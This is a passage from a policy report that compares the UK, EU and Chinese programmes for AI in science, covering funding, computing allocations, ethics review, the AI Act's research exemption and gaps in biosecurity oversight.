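| Offer | GPU hours | Period | Chips running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gateway" access for scientists who want to try AI | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | About 5 |
| Research call in the five priority fields | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | 6 months | About 46 to 228 |
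| "System takeover" for missions | Up to 1,400,000 | 2 weeks | About 4,170 |

The government says that a system takeover would use about 80% of capacity. Isambard-AI, the country's main AI supercomputer, opened in Bristol in July 2025 and has 5,448 AI chips. The whole machine can supply about 1.83 million GPU hours in two weeks (336 hours). An allocation of 1.4 million GPU hours would be 76% of this, which is close to the official figure and within what the machine could deliver.

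A takeover provides only 40% more computing than the largest six-month award, but about 13 times faster. It suits a team that needs to train one large model on thousands of chips at once, but almost everyone else has to wait during it. One takeover would use about 3% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity, so the government could grant several a year, though probably not one for every promising idea. The six-month awards compete for the same chips. If the machine did nothing else, it could support 23 of the largest awards at a time.

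A takeover provides about 40 times as many processor hours as AlphaFold's 11-day training run, on much faster chips. Smaller awards have already been useful. Oxford researchers received 10,000 GPU hours for work on cancer vaccines. An earlier call by the Sovereign AI Unit gave time to Gábor Csányi's team at Cambridge to develop MACE, a foundation model that predicts how molecules and materials behave, and to a team at Imperial College London that is building a health model called Nightingale AI.

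In the progress report, the government promised to increase the supercomputing capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026, with a £36 million upgrade. It has also earmarked up to £250 million for cloud computing. According to a UK government press release, a separate £45 million computer for fusion research, called Sunrise, was due to start in June 2026 at Culham in Oxfordshire.

The government planned to review the computing calls every 12 months to assess how well they serve the missions and whether the approach is effective. The review's stated scope does not include the safety of the models that scientists train.

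### What the strategy says about safety

The strategy contains more about the safety of AI in research than the Genesis Mission order does, but nearly all of it consists of plans. These are the main passages:

| Subject | The government's words | Effect on recipients |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that carry out the whole research process | Work with their developers to "develop a framework for safe deployment in the UK science ecosystem" | None until the framework exists and a funder adopts it |
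| Biological security | Consider "domain specific issues of responsible and safe adoption, such as biological security implications" | None yet, since this is part of the work on the framework |
| General-purpose AI tools | "explore access-models that enable safe, transparent use" of them | None |
| AI agents in the drug mission | Seek to ensure that scientists "can safely deploy cutting-edge AI science agents" | None |
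| Research integrity | Follow the "national framework on research integrity" | Existing standards of honest and careful research |
| Sensitive data | Meet "all relevant ethical and legal obligations" and suitable cybersecurity requirements | Existing law, plus controls on access to health data |

The last two passages describe rules that already bind researchers. The research integrity framework is the Concordat to Support Research Integrity, an agreement between funders and universities. Universities must comply with it to receive grants from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. It is relevant because ministers worry that scientists will rely on tools that make errors or invent facts, but it governs scientists' conduct and sets no requirements for their models.

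Only the passage on a framework for AI scientists could lead to requirements on the AI itself. An "AI scientist" here is a system that forms a hypothesis, designs the experiment, analyzes the result and repeats the cycle. The government planned to develop the framework with the teams building these systems, partly through a call for proposals by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. It set no date for finishing the framework and did not say whether anyone would have to follow it. It answered none of the four questions that show whether a condition has force.

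It makes sense to talk to developers first, because the technology is new and officials who had never seen one of these systems in a laboratory might write useless rules. But the same action also promises a call for autonomous laboratories from the Sovereign AI Unit, and the strategy does not require the framework to be finished before that call opens. Companies that hope to automate discovery had already raised almost $1 billion when ministers published the strategy. If the funding comes first, the framework may end up describing whatever the funded laboratories already do.

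Biological security matters for the drug mission because a model that predicts toxicity so that chemists can avoid it could also help someone look for toxic compounds. The strategy doesn't require anyone to check a model for this kind of misuse before training it on a public supercomputer or releasing it. Existing laws on laboratory safety and dangerous pathogens still apply, but they mostly concern physical materials.

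UKRI came slightly closer to a binding condition in February 2026, when it published its first AI strategy. It says it will support the AI projects it funds to develop AI responsibly, with "appropriate tools and training, mandated where appropriate". This wording allows for a compulsory requirement, but does not specify which projects would face one or what they would have to do. Training scientists is also a weaker safeguard than testing their models. The strategy's foreword lists alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and malicious use among the issues that UKRI needs to understand. UKRI promised a delivery plan, which would be the natural place to turn the strategy into grant terms.

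### The AI Security Institute's separate role

The UK already has an organization that could test AI models for dangerous abilities, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. According to Clifford, it was the first such institute to test frontier models before release. AISI had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, according to the January 2026 progress report.

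AISI is also well funded. It received £240 million in the government's 2025 spending review, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. The £360 million total is more than two and a half times the AI for Science Strategy's maximum spending.

Yet the strategy doesn't mention AISI or formally connect the two programs. A team that wins a million GPU hours to train a biological model doesn't have to show the model to AISI. A university doesn't have to choose an AI agent that AISI has tested. A bad test result doesn't affect anyone's grant or computing time.

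Scientists may still benefit indirectly, because if AISI finds a weakness in a frontier model and the developer fixes it, every laboratory that uses the model is a little safer. But this works only for the models AISI tests, and its published count refers to frontier models. Much of the public computing time will be used to produce specialized models in biology or chemistry, which could pose their own dangers.

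Clifford's plan suggests one reason for keeping the two apart. He wanted any regulation of frontier models to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. Developers might share less with a tester that could also cost them public money. That is a real concern for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but much less of one for a university team asking for free time on a public machine. AISI, or another body with its methods, could limit testing to the few models that combine a large computing award with a risky subject. This would probably affect a handful of projects a year.

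### What changed in 2026

UKRI's February strategy committed the largest sum, £1.6 billion for AI over four years, making AI its biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030. The figure covers AI research, skills and support for business as well as AI for science. The announcement also lists the £137 million, the £250 million for cloud computing and the £36 million for Cambridge as previously announced by the government, so counting them again would overstate British spending.

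In June, UKRI put £60 million into two new AI research laboratories, one led by University College London and the other by Oxford. UKRI says one will work on open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other on ways for AI to learn without huge central data centers. Both laboratories will develop AI itself, so they would speed up science only indirectly. If they succeed, they could make capable AI cheaper for universities, but they could also make it harder for governments to control dangerous models by restricting access to large computers.

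Other money went to people and companies. A fellowship run by ARIA and the investment firm Pillar VC places AI specialists in British research groups, and its second round drew more than 1,400 applicants from 116 countries (ARIA, *The next companies coming out of UK science*, 2026). In October UKRI announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows in subjects from personalized medicine to nuclear safety. In November the Sovereign AI Unit gave money and computing time to Potential Sciences, a start-up that uses AI to design medicines (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026).

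The strategy also promised a handful of further missions during 2026. No second mission seems to have appeared by early December.

One likely reason is that DSIT, which was in charge of the strategy and was supposed to choose the new missions with UKRI, no longer exists. Andy Burnham abolished it within days of becoming prime minister in July. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and AISI moved to the center of government, while a renamed business department took over science. The document doesn't specify which of them is responsible for the AI for Science Strategy, which covers both of their areas about equally.

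Critics worried about this kind of gap. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found AI policy to be the most fragmented part of the new arrangement and warned that nobody might be able to grasp the whole of it. One consultant who works with the government told him they expected to get no work done before September or October. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, a think tank, criticized DSIT itself for low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress. In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026), a former ministerial adviser said that closing the department signaled a wish for a "fresh start" on science funding, which would put an inherited program like this one in some doubt.

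The government replied that technology and innovation are not separate sectors of the economy and that every department should work on them. It can also point to some continuity, because the two ministers who signed the strategy's foreword, Kanishka Narayan and Patrick Vallance, now run the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. AISI moved to the same office, so the people who promised a safety framework now work alongside the people who know how to test models. But the taskforce's stated purpose is growth and better public services, and its announcement doesn't mention the framework.

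Burnham's government has since spent more on AI security. The October budget included over £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The part closest to science is a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). As with the Genesis partnerships, it is hard to know how much these contributions really cost the companies.

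The lab could do a great deal for safety. The government acknowledges that AI may "lower barriers to harmful activity" in biology. The lab will start by improving the early detection of outbreaks and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments, which would help against both natural threats and those created by someone using AI. Its first tasks do not include checking the biological models that other scientists build with public money.

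## The European Union's AI in science strategy and RAISE

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, presented *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* on October 8, 2025. The strategy is a policy document, so it creates no legal duties for scientists or companies. Most of its funding comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's €93.5 billion research program. The strategy's main instrument is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" that the Commission launched in Copenhagen on November 3, 2025.

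EU research funding was already subject to an ethics review that can stop a project before it starts. Neither the Genesis Mission order nor the UK strategy sets up a comparable review. But the EU review mainly covers how scientists plan to do their research, and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI itself, exempts models made only for research.

### The Commission's case for a European program

The Commission relies heavily on the premise that Europe is falling behind. European researchers published more papers using AI than anyone else until 2017, when China and the United States began to overtake them. The EU now has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China, and it holds 3% of AI patents.

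These figures are a better measure of the AI industry than of science. A biologist in Lyon can use a model that a company trained in California, and two million researchers already use AlphaFold. The Commission's argument about dependence is stronger. Researchers told the Commission they struggle to get enough public computing time, and it worries that those who turn to private providers will become locked in to foreign companies' models.

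The Commission presents "trustworthy" AI as a European strength that will help scientists adopt the technology, whereas the White House warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy. The Commission cites a survey in which 81% of researchers had concerns about AI models, such as their accuracy or ethics, and 63% were concerned about a lack of guidelines. In another survey, only 38% of Europeans trusted scientific discoveries made with AI.

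The Commission holds that good rules will speed up science. This is plausible for rules on made-up citations and unreliable results, which waste scientists' time. It is less plausible for rules on dangerous abilities, because a model can be accurate and popular with scientists and still help someone make a toxin.

### From a "CERN for AI" to a virtual institute

Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while she was seeking a second term as Commission president. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where governments pool their money to build accelerators that few could afford alone. The Commission intends to keep von der Leyen's promise through RAISE, according to the research policy news service Science Business (2025).

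Scientists in RAISE stay at their own universities, join a network in their field and apply for grants, data and computing time. RAISE has no central laboratory or machine. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, described the task as "connecting the dots" between existing scientists.

A network is cheaper than a new laboratory and can include people who would never move to one. But CERN's members share a machine and a management, which gives them a strong reason to agree on priorities, while RAISE's participants share much less. National governments provide about 90% of public research funding in the EU, so the Commission can coordinate most of it only by persuading them.

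The choice also matters for safety, because a single laboratory could set one rule for every model that scientists train there and turn away anyone who breaks it. In a network, the rules depend on the grant, the operator of the supercomputer and the university that employs the scientists.

The Commission has been slow to set up RAISE's management. Two of its departments, one for research and one for digital policy, share responsibility for RAISE, according to notes of a June 2026 meeting from DZS (2026), a Czech agency for international education and research. A board of leading academics is supposed to oversee the research agenda. The Commission planned to set up the board by the end of 2025 but was still inviting applications until September 4, 2026 (ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026)).

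### Which calls serve science and which serve frontier AI

RAISE is meant to help researchers in every discipline use AI ("AI in science") and to support research that improves AI itself ("science for AI"). The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025), the press release for the launch, describes the second aim as "the development of frontier AI", which is bolder than the strategy's label suggests. The Commission expects the two to help each other, since advances in AI should give every field better tools.

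The pilot's funding calls, as Science Business listed them, lean heavily toward the first purpose:

| Call | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models for areas such as materials science and climate change | €30 million | AI in science, with some research on AI methods |
| Laboratory automation | €32 million | AI in science |
| Doctoral networks | €30 million | AI in science |
| Networks of excellence in materials science, agriculture and environmental science | €28 million | AI in science |
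| A secretariat to coordinate RAISE | €3 million | Both |

Each network of excellence would bring together leading laboratories in one field. In the Commission's example, a materials science network shares its data in a standard format, trains foundation models on it and uses automated laboratories to make and test what the models propose. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on an EU-backed website for researchers, adds that the networks could pay for exchanges and shared fellowships and work with companies on benchmarks for AI models.

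The automation call would help laboratories that already have digital equipment become autonomous, which is also an aim of the American and British programs. EURAXESS lists the call's budget as €33 million.

None of the calls pays for a frontier model, and the strategy promises a European Network of Frontier AI Labs but gives it no budget. The EU's money for frontier AI mostly comes from outside the pilot. The Commission has provided over €100 million for nine networks of AI laboratories and has committed another €70 million to large models that handle several types of data, such as text and images. These are small sums by the standards of frontier companies. The Commission quotes a 2024 judgment by Stanford researchers that no university can build a frontier system on par with industry.

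Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, seems to accept this. He told the Copenhagen conference that the EU was preparing to lead in whatever comes after large language models, perhaps AI based on physics, rather than trying "to chase the train now". The Commission has proposed a "moonshot" project on next-generation AI for the research program that starts in 2028. The plan is reasonable for a funder that can't outspend the leading companies, but it depends on a new approach overtaking language models, which have kept improving.

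### What the Commission has started, planned and proposed

The Commission has so far spent very little of the money it has announced for RAISE.

| Sum | Purpose | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €3 million | Coordination project | Launched in November 2025 |
| €107 million | Pilot grants, including €75 million for talent | Planned; the calls were still in draft in June 2026 |
| Up to €600 million | Time on AI gigafactories, very large data centers | Planned; depends on centers that nobody has yet built |
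| No separate sum | Datasets | Part of the networks' work and of other EU data programs |
| Over €3 billion a year | All Horizon Europe spending on AI | Target for 2028 |
| No figure | RAISE after the pilot | Proposed for the 2028–2034 EU budget |

The pilot's €107 million is less than the UK strategy's £137 million, although it has to serve 27 countries. The EU strategy gives the figure as €108 million, probably because of rounding, but the calls that Science Business listed add up to €123 million. The doctoral networks and networks of excellence on that list total €58 million, not the €75 million given for talent. The €75 million and the €32 million for automation add up to exactly €107 million, so the foundation models may have a separate budget, but the strategy counts them as part of the pilot. The individual amounts were probably still changing.

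The talent money is for training doctoral students in AI for science and for attracting researchers from abroad, as part of a wider EU campaign called Choose Europe. The Commission offers help with data instead of a fund for it, which may disappoint anyone who hopes for another Protein Data Bank. RAISE networks will identify and gather missing datasets, and new "Data Labs" at public supercomputing centers will clean and combine data from different sources.

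The target of more than €3 billion a year covers all of Horizon Europe's investment in AI, not just RAISE. Horizon Europe put €1.6 billion into AI in 2025, of which about €0.7 billion went to AI in science, so doubling would bring the science share to roughly €1.4 billion. The Commission wants to reach the target by 2028, the first year of the next long-term budget, which governments are still negotiating.

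The EU aims to double spending, whereas the Genesis Mission promises to double research productivity. Anyone can check whether the Commission meets its target, but meeting it wouldn't show that science had become faster. The Commission also plans to track scientific publications, important foundation models and datasets, and to report on the strategy by the end of 2027. The indicators it lists do not include accidents, misuse or safety test results.

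### The €600 million for gigafactories

The largest sum is for computing. The Commission wants Horizon Europe to pay up to €600 million, more than five times the pilot's grants, to reserve time on AI gigafactories for scientists and start-ups. These facilities would train and run very large models. This part of RAISE could also do the most for frontier AI, because the same machines could train a physics model or a general-purpose one.

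The gigafactories don't exist yet. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven of them, hoping for more than €10 billion from public budgets and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion of this was firm at the time (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Nobody bid, and in October the Commission extended the deadline to December 3 (Economía Digital, 2026, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*). In mid-November the plan was still part of a dispute between governments over the next EU budget (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). Even if good bids arrive in December, construction would take years.

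Until then, scientists have the AI Factories, smaller centers around the EU's public supercomputers. The Commission expects them to more than triple the AI computing capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers. Selected EU-funded projects get priority there and don't have to go through another peer review. This saves researchers time, but the reviewers at the grant stage have to catch any danger, because no second group has to look at a project before it trains a large model.

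### Researchers' criticisms and the Commission's replies

Many scientists at the Copenhagen launch liked the idea of RAISE, but several couldn't tell what it was. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the AI industry, attended three sessions on it and told Science Business, "I still have no idea what it is in concrete terms." Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure". He agreed that Europe needed more coordination, but pointed out that some fields lack data while others lack computing power or skilled people.

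Russo answered that RAISE connects existing strengths and would let a biologist in Copenhagen or a climate scientist in Warsaw use large-scale AI. She also argued that the United States and China were strong in AI but had no strategy for AI in science. That second argument was weak, because the Commission had written a month earlier that both countries had launched national initiatives for AI in science. Trump signed the Genesis Mission order three weeks after Russo's answer.

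The most common complaint was that there was too little money. Benaich thinks that EU investments in AI are 10 to 100 times too small. The heads of two associations of research universities supported RAISE but wanted much more funding after the pilot. The Commission essentially replied that RAISE is a pilot and that the real expansion should come in 2028. That is a fair reply, but the Commission can't promise money that governments and the European Parliament haven't approved yet.

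The most serious criticism seems to be that Horizon Europe is slow. Most of the calls belong to the 2026–27 work program, so projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Thomas Riisgaard Hansen, who runs Digital Research Centre Denmark, wished the money had been available "tomorrow". By comparison, the main Genesis call took about four months from opening to the choice of winners.

Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, added that Horizon projects are hard to change once they begin. Some of those running in 2025 had fixed their plans before ChatGPT came out. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, agreed and said she wanted to let scientists change course mid-project. This flexibility would let a team respond to a newly discovered danger, but the team could also end up building something quite different from what the ethics reviewers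 approved.

### The RAISE Hub and the company pledges

The Commission launched the RAISE Hub on October 15, 2026, at its next AI in Science Summit, in Dublin. The Hub is a website where researchers can look for people, data, computing power and expertise (EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026)). An online forum and an "observatory" on AI in science also opened. The Hub seems closer to a directory than to the American platform, where scientists can log in and use a frontier model.

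The summit also brought the first pledges from outside organizations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), they came from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the drug company Sanofi, the publishers Elsevier and Frontiers, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the AI developers Mistral and Google DeepMind. Pledges can be money, but the Commission mainly wants in-kind contributions, such as access to AI models, computing time, software licenses, data and training.

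A day before the Hub opened, Google offered up to 200 European scientists access to its frontier models and to tools such as AlphaFold 3 (Tech.eu's *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models* (2026)). The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the offer includes $3 million in computing credits, an average of $15,000 per scientist. That could pay for a fair amount of model use but not for training a large model. It is unclear whether this offer is the same as Google DeepMind's RAISE pledge.

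The French company Mistral has partnered with CERN to build a "Large Physics Model" trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. When protons collide in CERN's accelerator, a long chain of specialized programs turns the detector signals into a list of particles. The model would learn the whole chain, and could also flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors. So far the two have signed only a statement of intent, and they haven't announced a budget.

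This is a good project for a public laboratory. CERN has about a million terabytes of experimental data, physicists can check the model against simulations with known answers, and CERN wants the whole field to share the results. The model would be a specialized tool, but Mistral also makes general-purpose models and would gain experience with an unusually demanding dataset, so the terms on which it may reuse what it learns matter.

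The Commission announced that an organization must promise "sustained support for AI in science" beyond its direct commercial interests in return for a place on the list. Despite the headline in The Brussels Times, this is not a condition about ethics. The announced terms don't require a company to promise that its model has passed a safety test or that it will report misuse by scientists.

Even the commercial condition is hard to apply, since giving away access to a model also promotes it. The Commission will review the initiative every year, and future summits will cover the pledges and their progress. A company that failed to deliver might be embarrassed, but the announcement provides for no independent check and no penalty.

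### Ethics review and guidelines for grant holders

The terms are stricter for scientists who take EU money. Under Horizon Europe's rules, applicants complete an ethics self-assessment in their proposals, stating whether the project involves people, personal data, animals or AI. In a separate section on security, they state whether someone could misuse the results, including to develop chemical or biological weapons. Outside experts then screen the proposals in line for funding and look more closely at those with serious problems. They can ask for changes, which become part of the grant agreement. The Commission can reject a project it finds ethically unacceptable, or end one already under way.

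All four questions have clear answers for this condition. It also goes further than vetting people, because reviewers must consider what the research might produce.

However, the ethics review depends on applicants recognizing the dangers in their own work, and reviewers assess a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. A team may not know until after training whether its model can do something dangerous. The Commission promotes "ethics by design", meaning that developers should consider issues such as privacy and human oversight from the start. The strategy doesn't add a test of the finished model, so the review mostly covers scientists' conduct and, to a lesser extent, the AI itself.

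The European Commission also publishes *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) for scientists who use chatbots and similar tools. The guidelines tell researchers to consider whether AI is the right tool, take responsibility for what it produces, protect confidential material and disclose how they used it. The October 2026 version adds advice on AI agents and more detail on using AI to judge funding proposals (European Commission, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research*, 2026).

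Most of this is sensible, but the guidelines are "non-binding". A researcher who ignores them faces no penalty unless a university, journal or funder has made the advice a rule. Because the guidelines are flexible, the Commission has been able to revise them twice in 2026 alone, which would be very difficult with a law.

RAISE is still working out its own approach. *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*, the web page of one of its expert groups, lists "How should legal and ethical frameworks evolve?" among the questions for the group to answer. The group's work will contribute to RAISE's research agenda, which could influence what the EU funds after 2027.

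### The AI Act's exemption for research

The AI Act exempts AI systems and models that developers build and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Commission describes this as support for scientific freedom. The exemption is also practical, because researchers build thousands of experimental models that never leave the laboratory, and few of them could hurt anyone. Requiring legal paperwork for each one would slow research for almost no gain in safety.

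But the exemption depends on why someone built a model, not on what the model can do, so a biological model built for scientific research can qualify even if it is dangerous.

The Commission acknowledges in the strategy that biological AI models can now generate new biological agents from scratch, and that the risk of misuse requires "special mitigation measures". It refers developers of general-purpose models to the AI Act and its accompanying guidance, but those documents offer little to a team whose model is highly specialized or exempt as research. The strategy's list of actions doesn't fill this gap, because it contains no biosecurity requirement.

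How the exemption applies to spin-offs is also unsettled. Models often begin in a university and later become a company's product, so the Commission promised to assess these cases.

### From a RAISE grant to a public release

Suppose several universities win a grant through a RAISE network on environmental pollution. They want to build a model that designs enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, to break down pesticides in soil.

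Scientists answer ethics and security questions in their application. If they mention that their model might also help someone design a harmful protein, the reviewers can demand precautions, such as leaving data on toxins out of the training set. If they don't mention this risk, an expert may still notice it. Once the reviewers approve the plan, the team gets priority on a public supercomputer without another peer review.

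The AI Act doesn't apply while the team trains the model and uses it for its own research. It probably still doesn't apply if the team shares the model with another university for the same purpose. The ethics commitments in the grant agreement remain in force, but they cover only what the reviewers thought to ask for.

After the project ends, the team wants to release the model. If a spin-off company sells it to farmers or chemical firms, research is no longer its sole purpose and the exemption should end. If the university puts it online for free, the answer is less clear, because the Act's duties generally begin when someone supplies AI in the course of a commercial activity. A "research use only" label would strengthen the university's case, but it wouldn't stop people from downloading the model for other purposes.

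Even without the exemption, the model might not have to undergo a safety test. The Act's duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to the most capable of these. A model that only designs enzymes probably isn't general-purpose. Other strict rules cover particular high-risk uses, such as some medical products, and cleaning soil is unlikely to count. The team could therefore release a model with a real potential for misuse without breaking the AI Act at any stage.

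The Commission could close much of this gap by using the grant agreement to require a test before the release of any biological model that its reviewers consider risky. It could get the expertise from its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, which is due to open a hub in 2027 to evaluate AI models in strategic scientific fields, in cooperation with the office that oversees the AI Act. The hub is meant to assess models' abilities and trustworthiness, but the strategy doesn't require grant holders to submit their models or give the hub power to delay a release.

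## China's AI Plus initiative and its science programs

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its AI Plus policy on August 26, 2025, six weeks before the European strategy. The policy aims to bring AI into nearly every part of the economy and society, and it puts science and technology first among six fields. It has no budget and no calls for proposals. It sets goals for ministries and provinces, which write the plans and find the money. Most of China's measures to support AI for science therefore appear in later documents from the science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and local governments such as Beijing's.

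### The science items

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is a set of "opinions", a type of document in which a higher body instructs lower ones. The science field has three items. The first is to speed up original discoveries, or going "from zero to one". For this the State Council wants:

- new research methods built around AI
- large scientific models, which are much the same as scientific foundation models
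- AI upgrades for research platforms and major scientific facilities
- open, shared datasets of high quality, so that scientists can combine different kinds of data

The list resembles the American, British and European ones, but the State Council doesn't choose a problem for scientists to solve, whereas the UK did with its 100-day drug mission.

The second item covers moving "from 1 to N", or turning one result into many products. For example, a laboratory might make a few grams of a new battery material, which factories would then produce by the ton. The State Council wants AI to link research, engineering and product launches, especially in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks. It also wants new research questions to come from industry demand.

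Under the third item, researchers in philosophy and the social sciences should work with AI and study how it affects human judgment and ethical norms.

In a provision outside the science field, the State Council encourages universities to count open-source contributions toward students' course credits and professors' records. A researcher could therefore benefit professionally from putting a model online for anyone to download. The opinions don't pair this encouragement with a safety check before release.

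### Targets for devices and agents

The opinions set numerical targets for AI adoption but none for scientific discovery, so China could meet them without speeding up science. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include AI phones, connected cars and household robots.

The State Council doesn't say whether the rate in its targets refers to people, companies or devices sold. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, takes it to mean that over 70% of people will use these products daily, and compares the expected pace of adoption to that of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018. It also compares AI Plus with Internet Plus, a 2015 policy in which AI was only the eleventh item. Internet Plus mostly connected people with existing services, such as restaurants and taxis, whereas AI Plus is supposed to change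 how people produce things and create knowledge.

In its AI Plus document, the State Council bases its case on China's plentiful data, complete industrial system and many places to apply AI. These are mainly economic strengths, and they support an argument about growth at least as well as one about scientific discovery. Although science comes first in the document, most of the text is about other things.

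### How ministries and provinces carry out the opinions

The State Council addressed the opinions to every provincial government and central ministry. It put the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, in charge of coordination. Each ministry and province adapts the instructions to its own circumstances, and officials are supposed to spread the approaches that work.

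To carry out the opinions, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wrote a plan for AI in software, reproduced in China News Service's *工信部印发《“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案》* (2026). Its targets are much easier to check than those in the opinions. By 2028, AI programming tools should reach 20,000 of the larger software companies, and the industry should have 100 showcase applications of AI agents. The ministry encourages local governments to make good use of "existing" funds and policies to pay for software companies' upgrades, so an instruction can pass through two levels of government without either adding money.

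Provinces have also adopted AI plans. Sichuan's has 20 main tasks, including AI for scientific research (Li and Zhou, 2026, *四川将“人工智能+”列为一号创新工程*). Officials who oversee an industry there must also promote AI in it, much as they already have to ensure workplace safety and attract investment. The province wants to increase its AI computing capacity from about 38 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) to 100 by 2030. Guangdong adopted a plan specifically for AI in research in June 2026 (Lu, 2026, *广东出台省级AI科研专项方案*).

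In a speech on July 8, 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to "empower" scientific research, according to Science & Technology Review's *倒计时30天！15位院士任会议主席！2026科学智能大会前瞻* (2026). In October, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly called for the full implementation of AI Plus.

This system can start a lot of activity quickly, and a province with strong chemistry departments can choose different priorities from one with telescopes. But it makes it hard to tell who is responsible. Energy Secretary Wright is responsible for the Genesis Mission as a whole, while AI Plus divides the work among dozens of ministries and provinces. The opinions don't require any of them to report whether scientists are discovering more.

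### The national program that began in 2023

China's national AI-for-science program predates AI Plus. In March 2023, two and a half years before the EU strategy, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) launched a project to promote AI in advanced research. Xinhua's *China launches project to promote use of AI in sci-tech research* (2023) reported that the project would focus on basic science and on practical fields such as drug development, gene research and breeding. *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023) also lists new materials among the practical fields and names mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy as the basic disciplines.

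Xu Bo, who leads the expert group for a major national AI project and heads the academy's Institute of Automation, explained the reasons to Xinhua (2023). He described AI as a new way of doing research, after experiment, theory and computation. He said China had fast-improving AI, growing data and computing power, and many scientific problems to apply them to, but could better organize the work as a system, design large projects and bring disciplines together. The ministry and NSFC hoped that central coordination would help.

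A call for proposals followed within days, under an NSFC program on AI methods that people can understand and that work on unfamiliar problems. The NSFC's *Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2023) prominently lists uses in medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics among the year's priorities. Like RAISE, the program supports both AI research and scientists' use of AI. Work on models that people can understand could also help with safety, although the main reason to fund it here seems to be better science.

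### The ministry's and the academy's plans for 2026–2030

China's government works in five-year periods, and the current one began in 2026. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that runs a large network of research institutes, published its plan for the period on September 28, 2026. Lu (2026), in *中国科学院发布“十五五”规划*, reported that it has a separate chapter on AI, with four kinds of infrastructure:

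| Infrastructure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Panshi, a scientific foundation model | A general model that scientists can adapt to their own fields |
| AI scientist systems | Agents that take on more of the research process, such as planning experiments and analyzing the results |
| Scientific corpora | Large organized collections of scientific text and data for training models |
| Scientific data centers | Storage and management of research data |

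Panshi, called ScienceOne in English, already exists, and the academy launched a larger set of models, ScienceOne 100, on April 28, 2026. Zeng Dajun, a researcher at the Institute of Automation, told China Daily that AI was making science more efficient and raising its quality. The new system is meant to replace scattered projects with a shared platform, which is also the Genesis Mission's main idea. The academy will also build a management platform with a "capability map" showing what each of its scientists can do.

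The science ministry presented its own priorities a day later. Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026) reported that the minister, Yin Hejun, wanted scientists to adopt AI faster. He also listed "intelligent scientist systems" as a subject of basic research, alongside nuclear fusion and synthetic biology. The ministry is therefore interested in studying how to automate research, as well as in giving scientists better tools.

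Officials disagree somewhat, or at least differ in emphasis, about how much freedom researchers should have. Vice minister Zhang Guangjun wants to end the habit of producing results before thinking about their use, and he wants projects, data, talent and funding to go to companies. Yet the same week, the academy began a program for 10 projects on questions such as dark matter and synthetic cells. Its researchers will have fewer preset targets, less pressure to publish and more room to fail, according to Ma (2026) in *China steps up frontier science push with new program*.

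Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, told Ma that this tolerance is necessary because unprecedented research fails more often. He seems right. If evaluators want quick results, scientists will probably use AI on problems that have plenty of data and are likely to succeed, which would help more with extending existing work ("from 1 to N") than with making original discoveries ("from zero to one").

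### Beijing's 18 tasks

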